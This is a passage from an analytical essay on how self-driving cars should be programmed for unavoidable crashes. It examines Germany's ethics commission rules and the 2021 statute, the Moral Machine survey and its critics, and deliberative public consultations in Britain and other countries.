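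The commission also worried about self-determination. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could decide for herself whether to drive over the cliff to her death or risk killing the children. In a self-driving car, somebody else has already made that decision. The commission thought this would deprive the person in the car of moral autonomy, even if the programmer's choice matched what most people consider right. It also thought the state might end up prescribing the correct way to die.

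On its own, the worry about autonomy would count against any program, since even a car that only brakes carries out a decision somebody else made. The commission did not draw that conclusion, and under its rule 6, introducing automated driving may even be ethically required if it prevents harm. The worry is more convincing as a reason to keep programmed decisions few and general, and in particular not to program a car to kill its own passenger.

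### The ruling on hijacked planes

Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents. It also bans what the commission calls offsetting, which means weighing some human lives against others so that a car may sacrifice one person for several. However, a general program that aims to injure fewer people "may be justifiable". Under the rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

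The second and third provisions seem to contradict each other, and the commission's attempt to reconcile them starts from a court case. Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner about to be used as a weapon against people on the ground. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power. As the BMVI report explains the judgment, the state may not sacrifice innocent people for the benefit of other potential victims, because that would use them as a mere instrument and deny that they are persons in their own right. This follows from Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. The commission noted that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute the judgment, but thought lawmakers should observe it.

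Applied directly to cars, the judgment would seem to forbid steering into one person to save five, but the commission argued that crash programming is different in two ways. The programmer works with probabilities and does not know who the victims will be. And a program that minimises the number of victims could be in everyone's interest, provided it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Even the people it eventually killed would then have had reason to agree to it beforehand. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers the general risk of infection. Vaccination is in everyone's interest because nobody knows in advance who will be harmed.

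In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Lütge said that the hijacked plane contains real people whom we can identify, while general programming reduces casualties without anyone knowing or classifying the victims beforehand. He added that numbers are not all that matters, since a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several. The commission's report likewise treats death as worse than injury, so a program that only counted the people hit would not satisfy it.

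The contrast with the plane is less sharp than it first seems. The Aviation Security Act was also a general rule, passed by parliament without knowing which flight it might apply to. And by the time a car steers towards somebody, that person is as real and identifiable as any airline passenger. The two cases differ because someone would still have had to order a particular plane shot down, whereas the car's software runs without any further human decision. That difference may matter to whether anyone has treated the victims as instruments. But relying on it is hard to reconcile with rule 8, where the commission objected to programmed life-and-death choices precisely because no responsible person judges the individual case.

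### Would everyone agree to fewer victims?

An invented example can test the commission's argument about everyone's interest. Suppose there are 1,000 unavoidable crashes a year, each with one person on one side and three on the other, and that everyone the car hits dies. Cars that choose at random kill an average of two people per crash, or 2,000 a year. Cars that always spare the larger group kill 1,000. The 4,000 people in these crashes face a 50% risk of death if the choice is random and a 25% risk if the cars spare the larger group. Someone who doesn't know which side they will be on should prefer cars that spare the larger group.

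Real people do have some idea. Let *q* be the share of such crashes in which a particular person would be the one alone:

risk of death if the car chooses at random = 50%

risk of death if the car always spares the larger group = *q*

The average value of *q* is 25%, but for someone who always walks alone it is 100%, and the program doubles their risk. Everyone with a *q* above 50% would be safer with the random choice. A parent who usually has children along is much safer under the program, while a widower who shops alone is at greater risk. The program reduces total deaths, but the commission's argument requires it to reduce everyone's risk equally, and it does not.

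The commission could reply that self-driving cars should be compared with human drivers. If the cars crashed far less often, the widower's overall risk would fall even if the software sometimes worked against him. This is a reasonable defence of introducing the cars, but a weaker defence of the program, because the widower would be safer still if the same cars followed a different rule in the rare cases in which they must choose.

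### The question the commission left open

The commission refused to infer from its comparison with vaccination that lives are interchangeable or that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classified every killing or serious injury by a self-driving car as wrong, without exception, and called the individual "sacrosanct". But it thought the case might be different if several lives were already in immediate danger and all that remained was to save as many innocent people as possible. Then it seemed reasonable to demand the course of action in which the fewest people would die. The commission admitted that it had neither finished this discussion satisfactorily nor reached full consensus, and it recommended further study.

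One possible reading of rule 9 is that a car may hit the smaller number of people already in danger but may not hit someone who is safe. For example, if a car skids towards four people on an icy road and can steer just enough to hit either one of them or the other three, it may steer towards the one, because all four are already in danger. If a car is heading for three people in its lane and could avoid them by mounting the pavement, where it would kill someone who was in no danger, rule 9 forbids it to swerve because that would sacrifice the person on the pavement.

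This reading makes sense of most of the text, but software would need a definition of being in danger. The planning program by Geisslinger and colleagues gives every road user a probability of being hit, which is hardly ever exactly zero, so an engineer would have to choose the probability at which a person counts as in danger. The commission suggested no figure. The Moral Machine's scenes are just as hard to classify. The car has no brakes and two open paths, so one could say it endangers everyone in the scene or only the group straight ahead.

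The commission compared collision-avoidance systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise such risks. That airbag has malfunctioned, whereas a car that steers into one person to spare three would be working as its makers intended. The comparison is therefore a better defence for a manufacturer whose car fails to avoid someone than for one whose car was designed to hit the smaller group.

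### Why personal features are a different matter

The report's section on these questions has "No selection of humans" in its heading, but its text is almost entirely about numbers and gives no separate argument for the ban on distinguishing by age or gender. Lütge gave one in his interview. Asked whether a car that must hit either a child or an older person should take their ages into account, he replied that human dignity is inviolable, so nobody may program a car along the lines of "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame".

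The commission's reasoning about numbers suggests a fuller argument against choosing by personal features. Suppose that in each of 1,000 crashes, the car must hit either a younger person or an older one. If it chooses at random, 1,000 people die and each person's risk is 50%. If it always spares the younger person, 1,000 people still die, but the risk rises to 100% for the older people and falls to zero for the younger. Old people know that they are old, so it is not in their interest to agree to this rule in advance. The same applies to men or people with a disability under a rule that disadvantages them.

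Age differs from gender because most people are first young and later old. Someone who could expect to live a whole life under a rule that spares the young might therefore accept a greater risk at 80 in return for a smaller one at eight. A child who dies also loses more years of life than an old person does. These are serious arguments for treating age differently, and they may explain why so many survey respondents do. But the first doesn't work for people who are already old when the rule takes effect, because they never had the smaller risk as children. The second means ranking people by the years they have left, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's view that each individual is sacrosanct.

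The ban applies only to unavoidable accidents. In ordinary traffic, rule 5 requires cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, so a car may slow down near children or give a frail pedestrian more room without violating rule 9. Geisslinger and colleagues left age out of their harm estimates altogether, which is more than the wording of rule 9 requires. But the line between ordinary driving and an unavoidable accident is hard to draw when a planner constantly trades small risks against each other.

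### Passengers and people outside the car

The commission also addressed the choice between a car's passengers and the people in front of it, which had worried respondents in the 2015 surveys. It held that no one may require a car's user to give up their life for others, even if the others can be saved no other way. Protecting oneself therefore does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. But the last provision of rule 9 forbids those involved in creating the risk to sacrifice those who are not.

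Lütge applied this to a child who suddenly appears on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop. Programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, he said, so "the only option is to brake as effectively as possible". The child may still die, which is consistent with rule 9 only if failing to stop in time is different from sacrificing the child. The rules do not spell out that distinction. They also do not define who counts as uninvolved. Someone on the pavement clearly does, but a pedestrian crossing the road might be considered part of traffic.

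In practice, a car following the two provisions would probably brake in its lane, which Davnall recommended for physical reasons. The provisions are also close to what people in the 2015 surveys wanted for their own cars, though not to what most of them considered moral.

### The rules beside the public's answers

The table compares the commission's positions with the choices of the Moral Machine's visitors and the results of later studies, including those from the website's sliders, which also let people ask for equal treatment.

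| Issue | Commission's position | Moral Machine dilemmas | When equal treatment was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals | People first | People first | People first |
| Number of victims | Offsetting banned, but programming for fewer injuries may be justifiable | Larger group | Larger group |
| Gender, fitness, social status | Car must ignore them | Female, fit and high-status people | Equal treatment |
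| Age | Car must ignore it | Younger people | Divided |
| Crossing on red or green | No rule | People crossing legally | Divided |
| Passengers or people outside | No duty to sacrifice oneself, no sacrifice of the uninvolved | Slightly in favour of pedestrians | Mostly equal treatment |

Awad and colleagues pointed out in the *Nature* article that rule 7 agrees with the strongest preference they measured, which was for sparing humans over animals. They also observed that rule 9 takes no clear position on sacrificing a few people to save many, and thought it useful for regulators to know that the public would strongly support such programming. They were right about the direction of the preference, but the website did not distinguish between people already in danger and people the car would have to endanger, and the commission's disagreement was about that distinction.

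For gender, fitness and status, the apparent conflict mostly disappears once people can choose equal treatment. It remains for age. Visitors spared the younger group in about three of four dilemmas, and later studies disagree about how many people would ignore age if they could. Awad and colleagues did not argue that governments must follow the public on age. They wrote that a government that gives children no special status has to explain why and prepare for the strong backlash that will inevitably follow when a self-driving car sacrifices children.

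The commission's report gives no such explanation, but Lütge offered one in his interview. When the interviewer suggested that most drivers would probably hit the older person, he answered that no human being with a moral framework would be making the decision, because the question was how to program a system for future scenarios. His answer responds directly to the kind of evidence the Moral Machine collected. The website asked what the car should do in one picture after another, and a person can lean towards the child in every picture while rejecting a general instruction to kill the old. But some people do accept a general instruction that favours children. When Bigman and Gray asked about policies, a substantial minority wanted cars to save children even when they could have chosen to ignore age.

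The severity of the backlash is a matter of conjecture, because the website measured choices before a crash, not reactions after one. The experiments by Meder and colleagues suggest that it would depend on what the car did, because participants judged a car worse for hitting somebody if it had swerved, but not if it had stayed in its lane. A car that braked in its lane and still killed a child might therefore cause less anger than one that steered into a child to avoid an adult, though this is an inference, since those experiments did not involve children. A rule that favoured the young could also provoke a backlash of its own if a car turned away from a teenager and killed a grandmother on the pavement.

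### From a recommendation to a statute

In August 2017 the federal government sent the commission's report to parliament with a plan of action (Bundesregierung, 2017). The government promised a legal framework that would make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents binding on the programming of cars. The plan names three of them: avoiding such situations as far as possible, always putting the prevention of injury to people before the prevention of damage to property, and never classifying people by personal features. That promise does not mention offsetting victims against one another or the number of victims. Elsewhere, the plan summarises the commission's view that programming for fewer injuries could be justifiable, but only within the limits set by the commission's bans. The government also promised to continue discussing dilemmas.

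The promise became law in 2021, when parliament added rules for cars without a driver to the Road Traffic Act. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill, contains the relevant provision in section 1e. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

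- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance and give the protection of human life the highest priority.
- If a danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not give any further weight to personal features.

The second condition corresponds to rule 7 and the third to the first part of rule 9. In its reasons for the bill, the government credits the commission and bases the provision on two guarantees in the Basic Law, human dignity and the right to life and physical integrity. Following the reasoning of rule 8, it argues that a law that tried to settle individual dilemmas would always have gaps, so a general framework for programming is more appropriate. It also repeats the commission's examples of personal features, which are age, gender, and physical or mental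 constitution.

Neither the provision nor the government's explanation of it mentions the number of victims. A manufacturer could argue that sparing the larger group reduces harm, as the first condition requires. A lawyer for the person killed could answer that the guarantee of human dignity, on which the government relies, forbids sacrificing one innocent person for others, as the Constitutional Court held in the case of the planes. Parliament thus enacted what the commission had agreed on but left open the question of numbers, which the commission had not settled.

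The provision seems to have caused little controversy in parliament. The transport committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), recommends many changes but leaves the three conditions unchanged. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats on the committee voted for the amended bill, the AfD and the Left Party voted against it, and the Greens abstained.

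The third condition may be hard to enforce. The manufacturer has to declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which issues the operating permit, that the vehicle meets all the technical requirements. According to the German government, the authority may accept this declaration for a transitional period where it cannot yet test a requirement. Software trained on examples of driving could learn to react differently to small or slow-moving figures, and so treat children or old people differently without anyone intending it. Checking that no line of code refers to age would be easy, but it would not rule this out.

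The law leaves other decisions to people. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely. This procedure answers one version of the question that De Freitas and his colleagues raised about ordinary driving, but it does not help in a crash. According to the government's explanation, the car must deal by itself with anything that has to be resolved at short notice, so the statute needs a rule for dilemmas.

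### Europe and the rules up to 2026

In 2019 the European Commission formed its own independent group of experts on the ethics of driverless vehicles. The group published 20 recommendations in September 2020 in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). They covered dilemma situations along with other subjects, including a culture of responsibility and teaching people about data and algorithms through public participation. One of the report's 14 authors, Jean-François Bonnefon, had helped measure the public's preferences in both the 2015 surveys and the Moral Machine, whose builders had hoped their findings would reach policy advisers.

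The German provision was still in force in May 2026, when the German parliament's research service described the current law in *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). The provision applies to level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within certain limits and, under the 2021 law, may drive only in areas that the authorities have approved. The requirements for level 3, in which the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over, contain no comparable rule about whom to protect in a crash. A level 3 system must, among other things, follow traffic law, let the driver override it at any time, and give enough warning before handing back control.

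Later legislation has dealt with other matters. A 2022 ordinance set out the detailed procedure for approving level 4 vehicles, and a 2025 ordinance allowed people to drive cars by remote control. A government bill introduced in early 2026 simplifies the legal terms for the lower levels of automation. The European Union has had its own approval procedure for fully automated driving systems since 2022, but carmakers can use it only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

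Few cars on German roads are subject to the ban on weighing personal features. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, neither level 3 nor level 4 systems had reached the market in significant numbers by May 2026. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for level 3 systems but announced early that year that they would stop offering them, because the technology was expensive and few customers wanted it. Many German cities were testing level 4 vehicles in public transport, and some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis by the end of the year.

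## Should quick answers guide policy, and what longer consultation adds

Germany settled most of these questions through a commission of experts and an act of parliament. The Moral Machine team thought that lawmakers should also know what the public prefers before they write such rules. Their case has three premises:

1. Self-driving cars can prevent deaths only if people buy them and tolerate them on the road.
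2. People will turn against the cars if the cars choose victims in ways that people find morally offensive.
3. Surveys can reveal in advance which choices would offend people.

Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers should know the results of such surveys, though they need not follow them.

### How well the premises hold up

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but the second has little direct evidence. In the 2015 surveys, people were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice them, but nobody has yet seen how the public reacts to a car that really chose a victim. The team pointed out in 2020 that the few crashes involving self-driving cars had drawn far more press coverage than all the other crashes of the same year, and argued that a single real dilemma could badly damage trust. This is plausible, but the best-known accidents, such as the one that killed Elaine Herzberg,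 did not involve a choice between victims, so they are weak evidence of how much the choice would matter.

Awad and colleagues themselves weaken the third premise. They write that preferences may change once cars make these decisions and people die, because the victims will then be identifiable. They think researchers will need the Moral Machine's figures as a baseline to measure that change. This is a good reason to collect the figures, but it also means a survey taken beforehand may not predict the anger it is supposed to help governments avoid.

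In 2020 the team gave an example of how a regulator could use the data. It took the five countries that the consulting firm KPMG had rated readiest for self-driving cars and compared how strongly the site's visitors from each preferred to spare people who crossed legally. The preference was stronger in the Netherlands and Singapore than in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The team inferred that a rule protecting law-abiding pedestrians at the expense of jaywalkers would probably be popular in the first two countries but might anger people in the other three. The data do not support the prediction of anger, because visitors from all 130 countries favoured the people who crossed legally, and a lower score means only weaker support for the rule.

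Some critics feared that asking about such crashes would put people off self-driving cars. To test this, the team compared the attitudes of people who had and had not come across the dilemmas before, and ran an experiment in which people saw one for the first time. The team found no statistical evidence in either case that the dilemmas made people trust the cars less or feel less excited about them.

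### Whether public agreement can justify a rule

The British philosopher John Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, calls the team's assumptions "breathtakingly reckless". He reconstructs their argument in four steps and argues that each one fails. First, researchers find out what public morality prefers. Second, they use the findings to claim that the public accepts these preferences, and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that the public's agreement gives these preferences moral licence. Fourth, they treat this licence as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle when those people's deaths would save its occupants.

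Harris draws partly on English law. In 1884 a court tried two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, who had killed a sick cabin boy and eaten him to stay alive. The judges held that necessity was no defence to murder, although much of the public sympathised with the sailors. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. But as Harris notes, the judges accepted necessity only in that case and set no precedent. A program for crashes would instead decide all later cases in advance.

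The reconstruction is only partly fair to Awad and colleagues. They deny that public agreement settles what is right, and visitors to their site slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, so the results don't support killing people outside the car to save those inside. But Awad and colleagues also hope that machines will "unerringly follow" a community's moral preferences, which comes close to the licence that Harris attacks. His objection applies most directly to the voting system of Noothigattu and his colleagues.

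Harris also cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that prejudice and personal aversion are not moral convictions, and so are not part of a community's morality, however many people share them. On this view, a preference for sparing executives over homeless people would become part of public morality only if people could give reasons for it, and people answered the website's dilemmas without being asked for any.

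Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) published a letter in *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist, had argued since the early 1990s that people who face an unfamiliar question often have no ready-made preference and work one out as they answer, so how a researcher asks the question affects the answer. The kidney studies, in which people changed their answers from one session to the next, fit this view. Awad and colleagues are also cautious about their data, but mainly because their sample was self-selected.

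First reactions are unstable, but they may help a government predict how people will respond to news of a crash better than careful answers would, because few people who read the news will have studied the subject for a day. To learn which rule people could defend to each other, a government needs their reasons.

Two philosophers, Seth Lazar and Colin Klein, made this second point in The Conversation when the *Nature* article came out. They wrote that machines should embody "our best judgements, not necessarily our first ones", and that online clicks capture what people think before they engage their judgement. They added that a car's decision is not justified just because most people prefer it, since a human driver who had killed a pensioner to save a child could hardly defend herself by citing a survey. In their view, democracies handle moral disagreement by having citizens debate and justify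 their choices to each other, and a survey cannot replace that process.

The Moral Machine team responded to the objection that people at a computer choose differently from drivers in an emergency by saying that it wanted the computer answers. Engineers can program a car in advance to do what people would like to do, so the car need not copy a frightened driver's reflexes. The team and its critics both want cars to follow people's calm judgement, but they disagree about whether 13 quick choices can capture it.

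### A rule for every car at once

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, shares several of these complaints. She adds that the website's labels are a poor guide to anyone's worth. Many homeless people are combat veterans, a "criminal" may have a conviction for marijuana use, and Larry Nassar, who molested hundreds of young gymnasts, was a doctor. She argues that the site invited visitors to choose based on bias because it showed them little besides these labels.

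But Jaques thinks the site's deepest fault is that users judged what one car should do in one crash. An algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy", she writes, and an answer that seems acceptable once may be terrible as a general rule. She draws on the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that a series of transactions can have disastrous results even if each one is just. Jaques therefore wants people to ask what kind of world a rule would create, and who would gain and lose in it.

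Jaques's main example is a supermarket car park where every car follows a rule to spare the young. Children could run around knowing the cars would avoid them. Old people would almost certainly be run over, because the cars would keep swerving towards them to miss the children. They would lose access to an ordinary public place, and she thinks nobody could claim they have less right than others to go shopping.

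This exaggerates the danger if the rule covers only unavoidable crashes. Cars move slowly in car parks and can usually stop. Suppose a town has 20,000 old residents, and once in ten years a car there must hit either a younger person or an older one. If the cars choose at random, each old resident's risk of dying this way is 1 in 400,000 a year. If they always spare the younger person, it is 1 in 200,000. The rule doubles the risk, which is unfair, but few people would stop shopping because of it.

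Her example works better for the small risks of ordinary driving. If cars passed slightly closer to old people to leave more room for children, they would do so thousands of times a day. Old people might notice and stay at home, while parents might watch their children less carefully. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not have considered such changes, because each scene ended with a single crash.

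Jaques applies the same test to other rules. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road. If cars gave less protection to people who crossed illegally, they would in effect impose the death penalty for jaywalking. She would rather change the surroundings, with guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines, and perhaps let chance decide the few remaining cases, but the Moral Machine did not offer its visitors any of these options.

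Jaques seems to expect that people who think about rules will reject a preference for the young. When Bigman and Gray asked about general policies, some people did not reject it, but the survey did not describe what such a policy would do to a town.

The Moral Machine team has also described choices between policies. Its 2020 article gives an example in which conventional cars kill 100 people, and either of two programs for self-driving cars would reduce that number to 20.

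| Cars | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Program A cuts deaths by about the same proportion in both groups, 81% for passengers and 75% for cyclists. Program B saves nearly all the passengers and almost none of the cyclists. Nobody could tell the two programs apart from a single crash, so choosing between them is a question about policy in Jaques's sense. The team concedes that the website's data do not answer it, but considers them a useful start for experiments that could.

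### What people say after a day or more

Awad and colleagues hoped their experiment would lead governments to "organize inclusive public consultations". Several organisers were already doing so through deliberative consultation, in which a smaller group receives information and discusses a question before giving its views.

Britain's Department for Transport held one such consultation between October and December 2018. According to *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019), 158 people completed at least two of three workshops in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook or Milton Keynes. The workshops lasted an evening, a full day and half a day, about two days in total. Recruiters used quotas to reflect the British population and described the topic only as "the future of transport", to avoid attracting mainly people with a special interest in it. Participants questioned specialists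 from industry, universities and government. In three of the five places, some also tried a simulator, a self-driving pod or a highly automated car.

In the second workshop, participants chose five concerns from a list of 33, which included road safety, affordability and the feeling of being in control. They then judged whether three imagined futures, with different levels of automation, would be better or worse than today on each concern they had chosen. This is close to Jaques's question about what kind of world a rule would create.

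Most participants were generally positive about self-driving vehicles, but they wanted to know whether the vehicles would be safe, whether everyone could use them, who would be in control, and how the country would manage the transition. They thought the government must regulate manufacturers closely and hold them responsible for accidents. Some suggested, without prompting, that cars carry a "black box" to establish who was at fault.

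Participants also changed their minds, and McCool could often explain why. Many began by worrying about insurance and legal liability. Most of those who talked to a specialist felt reassured after learning, among other things, that parliament had already passed a law on the subject and that manufacturers would bear much of the liability. Participants who did not get to talk to one kept worrying.

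The workshops spent little time on whom a self-driving car should spare. A few participants raised the question themselves, including one in Leeds who had seen a television programme and asked whether a car would choose an old person or a child. Some groups discussed automated life-and-death decisions, and many people were uncomfortable with programming cars to put some lives before others. This fits the support for equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's surveys, but the organisers did not ask about particular features such as age, or measure how many participants would want them ignored.

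The Department for Transport ran a larger project in 2022 and published the results in *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023). It recruited 177 people for three full-day workshops over three weeks, and another 64 for three half-days. The second group were people whose views the department particularly wanted to hear, such as teenagers, people over 65 and people with disabilities. The workshops took place in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton. Participants watched videos by experts, rode in a self-driving shuttle and a smaller pod, and played a role-playing game in which they made decisions about self-driving vehicles in their area.

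Before the workshops, 11% of participants surveyed by the organisers said they knew a fair amount about self-driving vehicles, and none said they knew a great deal. Afterwards, 68% said they knew a fair amount and 14% a great deal. People who had been undecided usually formed a positive opinion, while those who already had an opinion tended to keep it. Participants wanted self-driving vehicles introduced gradually, with affordable fares, consultation with local communities, and a focus on shared and public transport over private cars. The project's objectives did not include finding out whom a car should spare.

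Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs public debates, held the widest-ranging consultation. It began in 2018 with five simultaneous one-day events in France, attended by 361 people, 70% of whom had known little or nothing about the subject (Missions Publiques, 2019). In 2019 the debates spread to 17 cities and regions in nine countries in Europe, North America and Asia (Missions Publiques, *International Citizens’ Dialogue on Driverless Mobility*). Participants spent a day on six sessions and answered about fifty questions on subjects such as jobs, personal data and the mobility of people with disabilities. All the cities used the same procedure and selected participants in the same way (Polis, *Lille's citizens share their views on driverless mobility*, 2019).

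Chng, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility*, analysed the answers of 945 people in 15 cities. People in every city were optimistic about driverless transport and preferred to see it used in public transport. They trusted national governments most to lead its development, but they trusted vehicles less as the level of automation rose. Chng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the organisers introduced the levels one after another, which may have made each seem more difficult and dangerous than the one before. Framing may therefore affect a day of discussion as well as a quick survey.

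Interest in longer studies has continued. *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles A Multi-Method Study* (Cass, Brown and Nelson, 2025) presents the qualitative part of a British project that combines several methods.

### Breadth and depth

| | Moral Machine | British dialogue, 2018 | International debates, 2019 | British trial, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.3 million | 158 | 945 | 241 |
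| Places | 233 countries and territories | 5 places | 15 cities | 3 places |
| Time per person | 13 choices per session | About two days | One day | Three full or half days |
| Information | Drawings and an optional description | Specialists, scenarios, some test rides | Videos and talks with officials and interest groups | Expert videos and test rides |
| Main question | Which group should the car spare? | What would make the vehicles acceptable? | What kind of driverless future do people want? | What role should the vehicles play locally? |

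The website's great advantage is that it asked the same kind of question everywhere, so researchers could compare 130 countries. Holding workshops like the British ones of 2018 in that many countries would take more than 20,000 participants and 1,950 workshops, each with its own staff and specialists. The British workshops had 158 participants across five places. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the 30 or so people in each place would have a margin of about 18. McCool warns that the findings are illustrative and that differences between the five places may not reflect geography. The international debates had about 63 people per city, so comparisons between cities are also rough.

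Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, gave the same warning about a discussion of driverless vehicles with 57 people in Greater Manchester. Its organisers had each table of participants agree on some conclusions together. This lets people with different views work out a shared position, which a survey can't do, but it leaves even fewer independent answers to count.

Small groups make up for this by giving reasons and raising questions nobody had asked them. In the British dialogue, participants cared about who would pay for the vehicles, who could use them and who would answer for accidents, none of which the Moral Machine covered. In the insurance discussions, participants explained what had reassured them. Such explanations offer a way to tell a considered change of mind from noise, which Keswani and his colleagues could not do from choices alone.

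Longer consultations also depend heavily on their organisers. The British dialogue was originally going to cover the government's role in developing the technology, but after talking to officials, the organisers gave this question lower priority to make time for vehicle sharing. In the 2022 project, one of the department's partners was Aurrigo, a manufacturer of self-driving vehicles, and the department wanted evidence that would help it win acceptance for the technology. The partners of the 2019 international debates included Airbus, the insurer Allianz and the transport operator Keolis.

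Such interests do not make the results worthless, and the British organisers took precautions. An oversight group that included road safety, cycling and older people's organisations commented on the 2018 materials, and the department commissioned an independent evaluation. But the choice of information matters especially when people know little beforehand. In 2022, participants were most impressed to learn that human error contributes to a high percentage of collisions, and from then on they broadly accepted that self-driving vehicles could make roads safer. The statistic alone is not enough to show this, because a machine can make mistakes that a human driver would not, as Uber's car did in Tempe. People who volunteer for workshops may also differ from those who don't. The 2022 participants were more optimistic about technology at the start than the other groups the department surveyed.

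The Moral Machine's designers also shaped its results, by leaving out an option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray were able to check the effect of that choice cheaply by asking a new sample a slightly different question. Repeating a three-week series of workshops with different experts or videos would cost far more, so organisers rarely learn how much their own choices affected the outcome.

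Even a day may feel short to participants. In Lille, one of the cities in the international debates, people asked for the discussion to "go beyond one day of dialogue", according to a presentation by Wiatrak and Mathieu (2019).

None of these consultations tested whether people would still hold the preferences recorded on the website after a longer discussion. The preference for the young is the obvious one to test, because surveys have produced conflicting results on it and the German rules forbid acting on it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a suitable method, the deliberative poll. A random sample answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend with briefing papers, experts and small-group discussions, and then answers the same questions again. The questions could include the website's dilemmas, the option of equal treatment, and Jaques's car park. A control group that answered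 the questionnaire twice without attending the weekend would show how much people's answers vary anyway.
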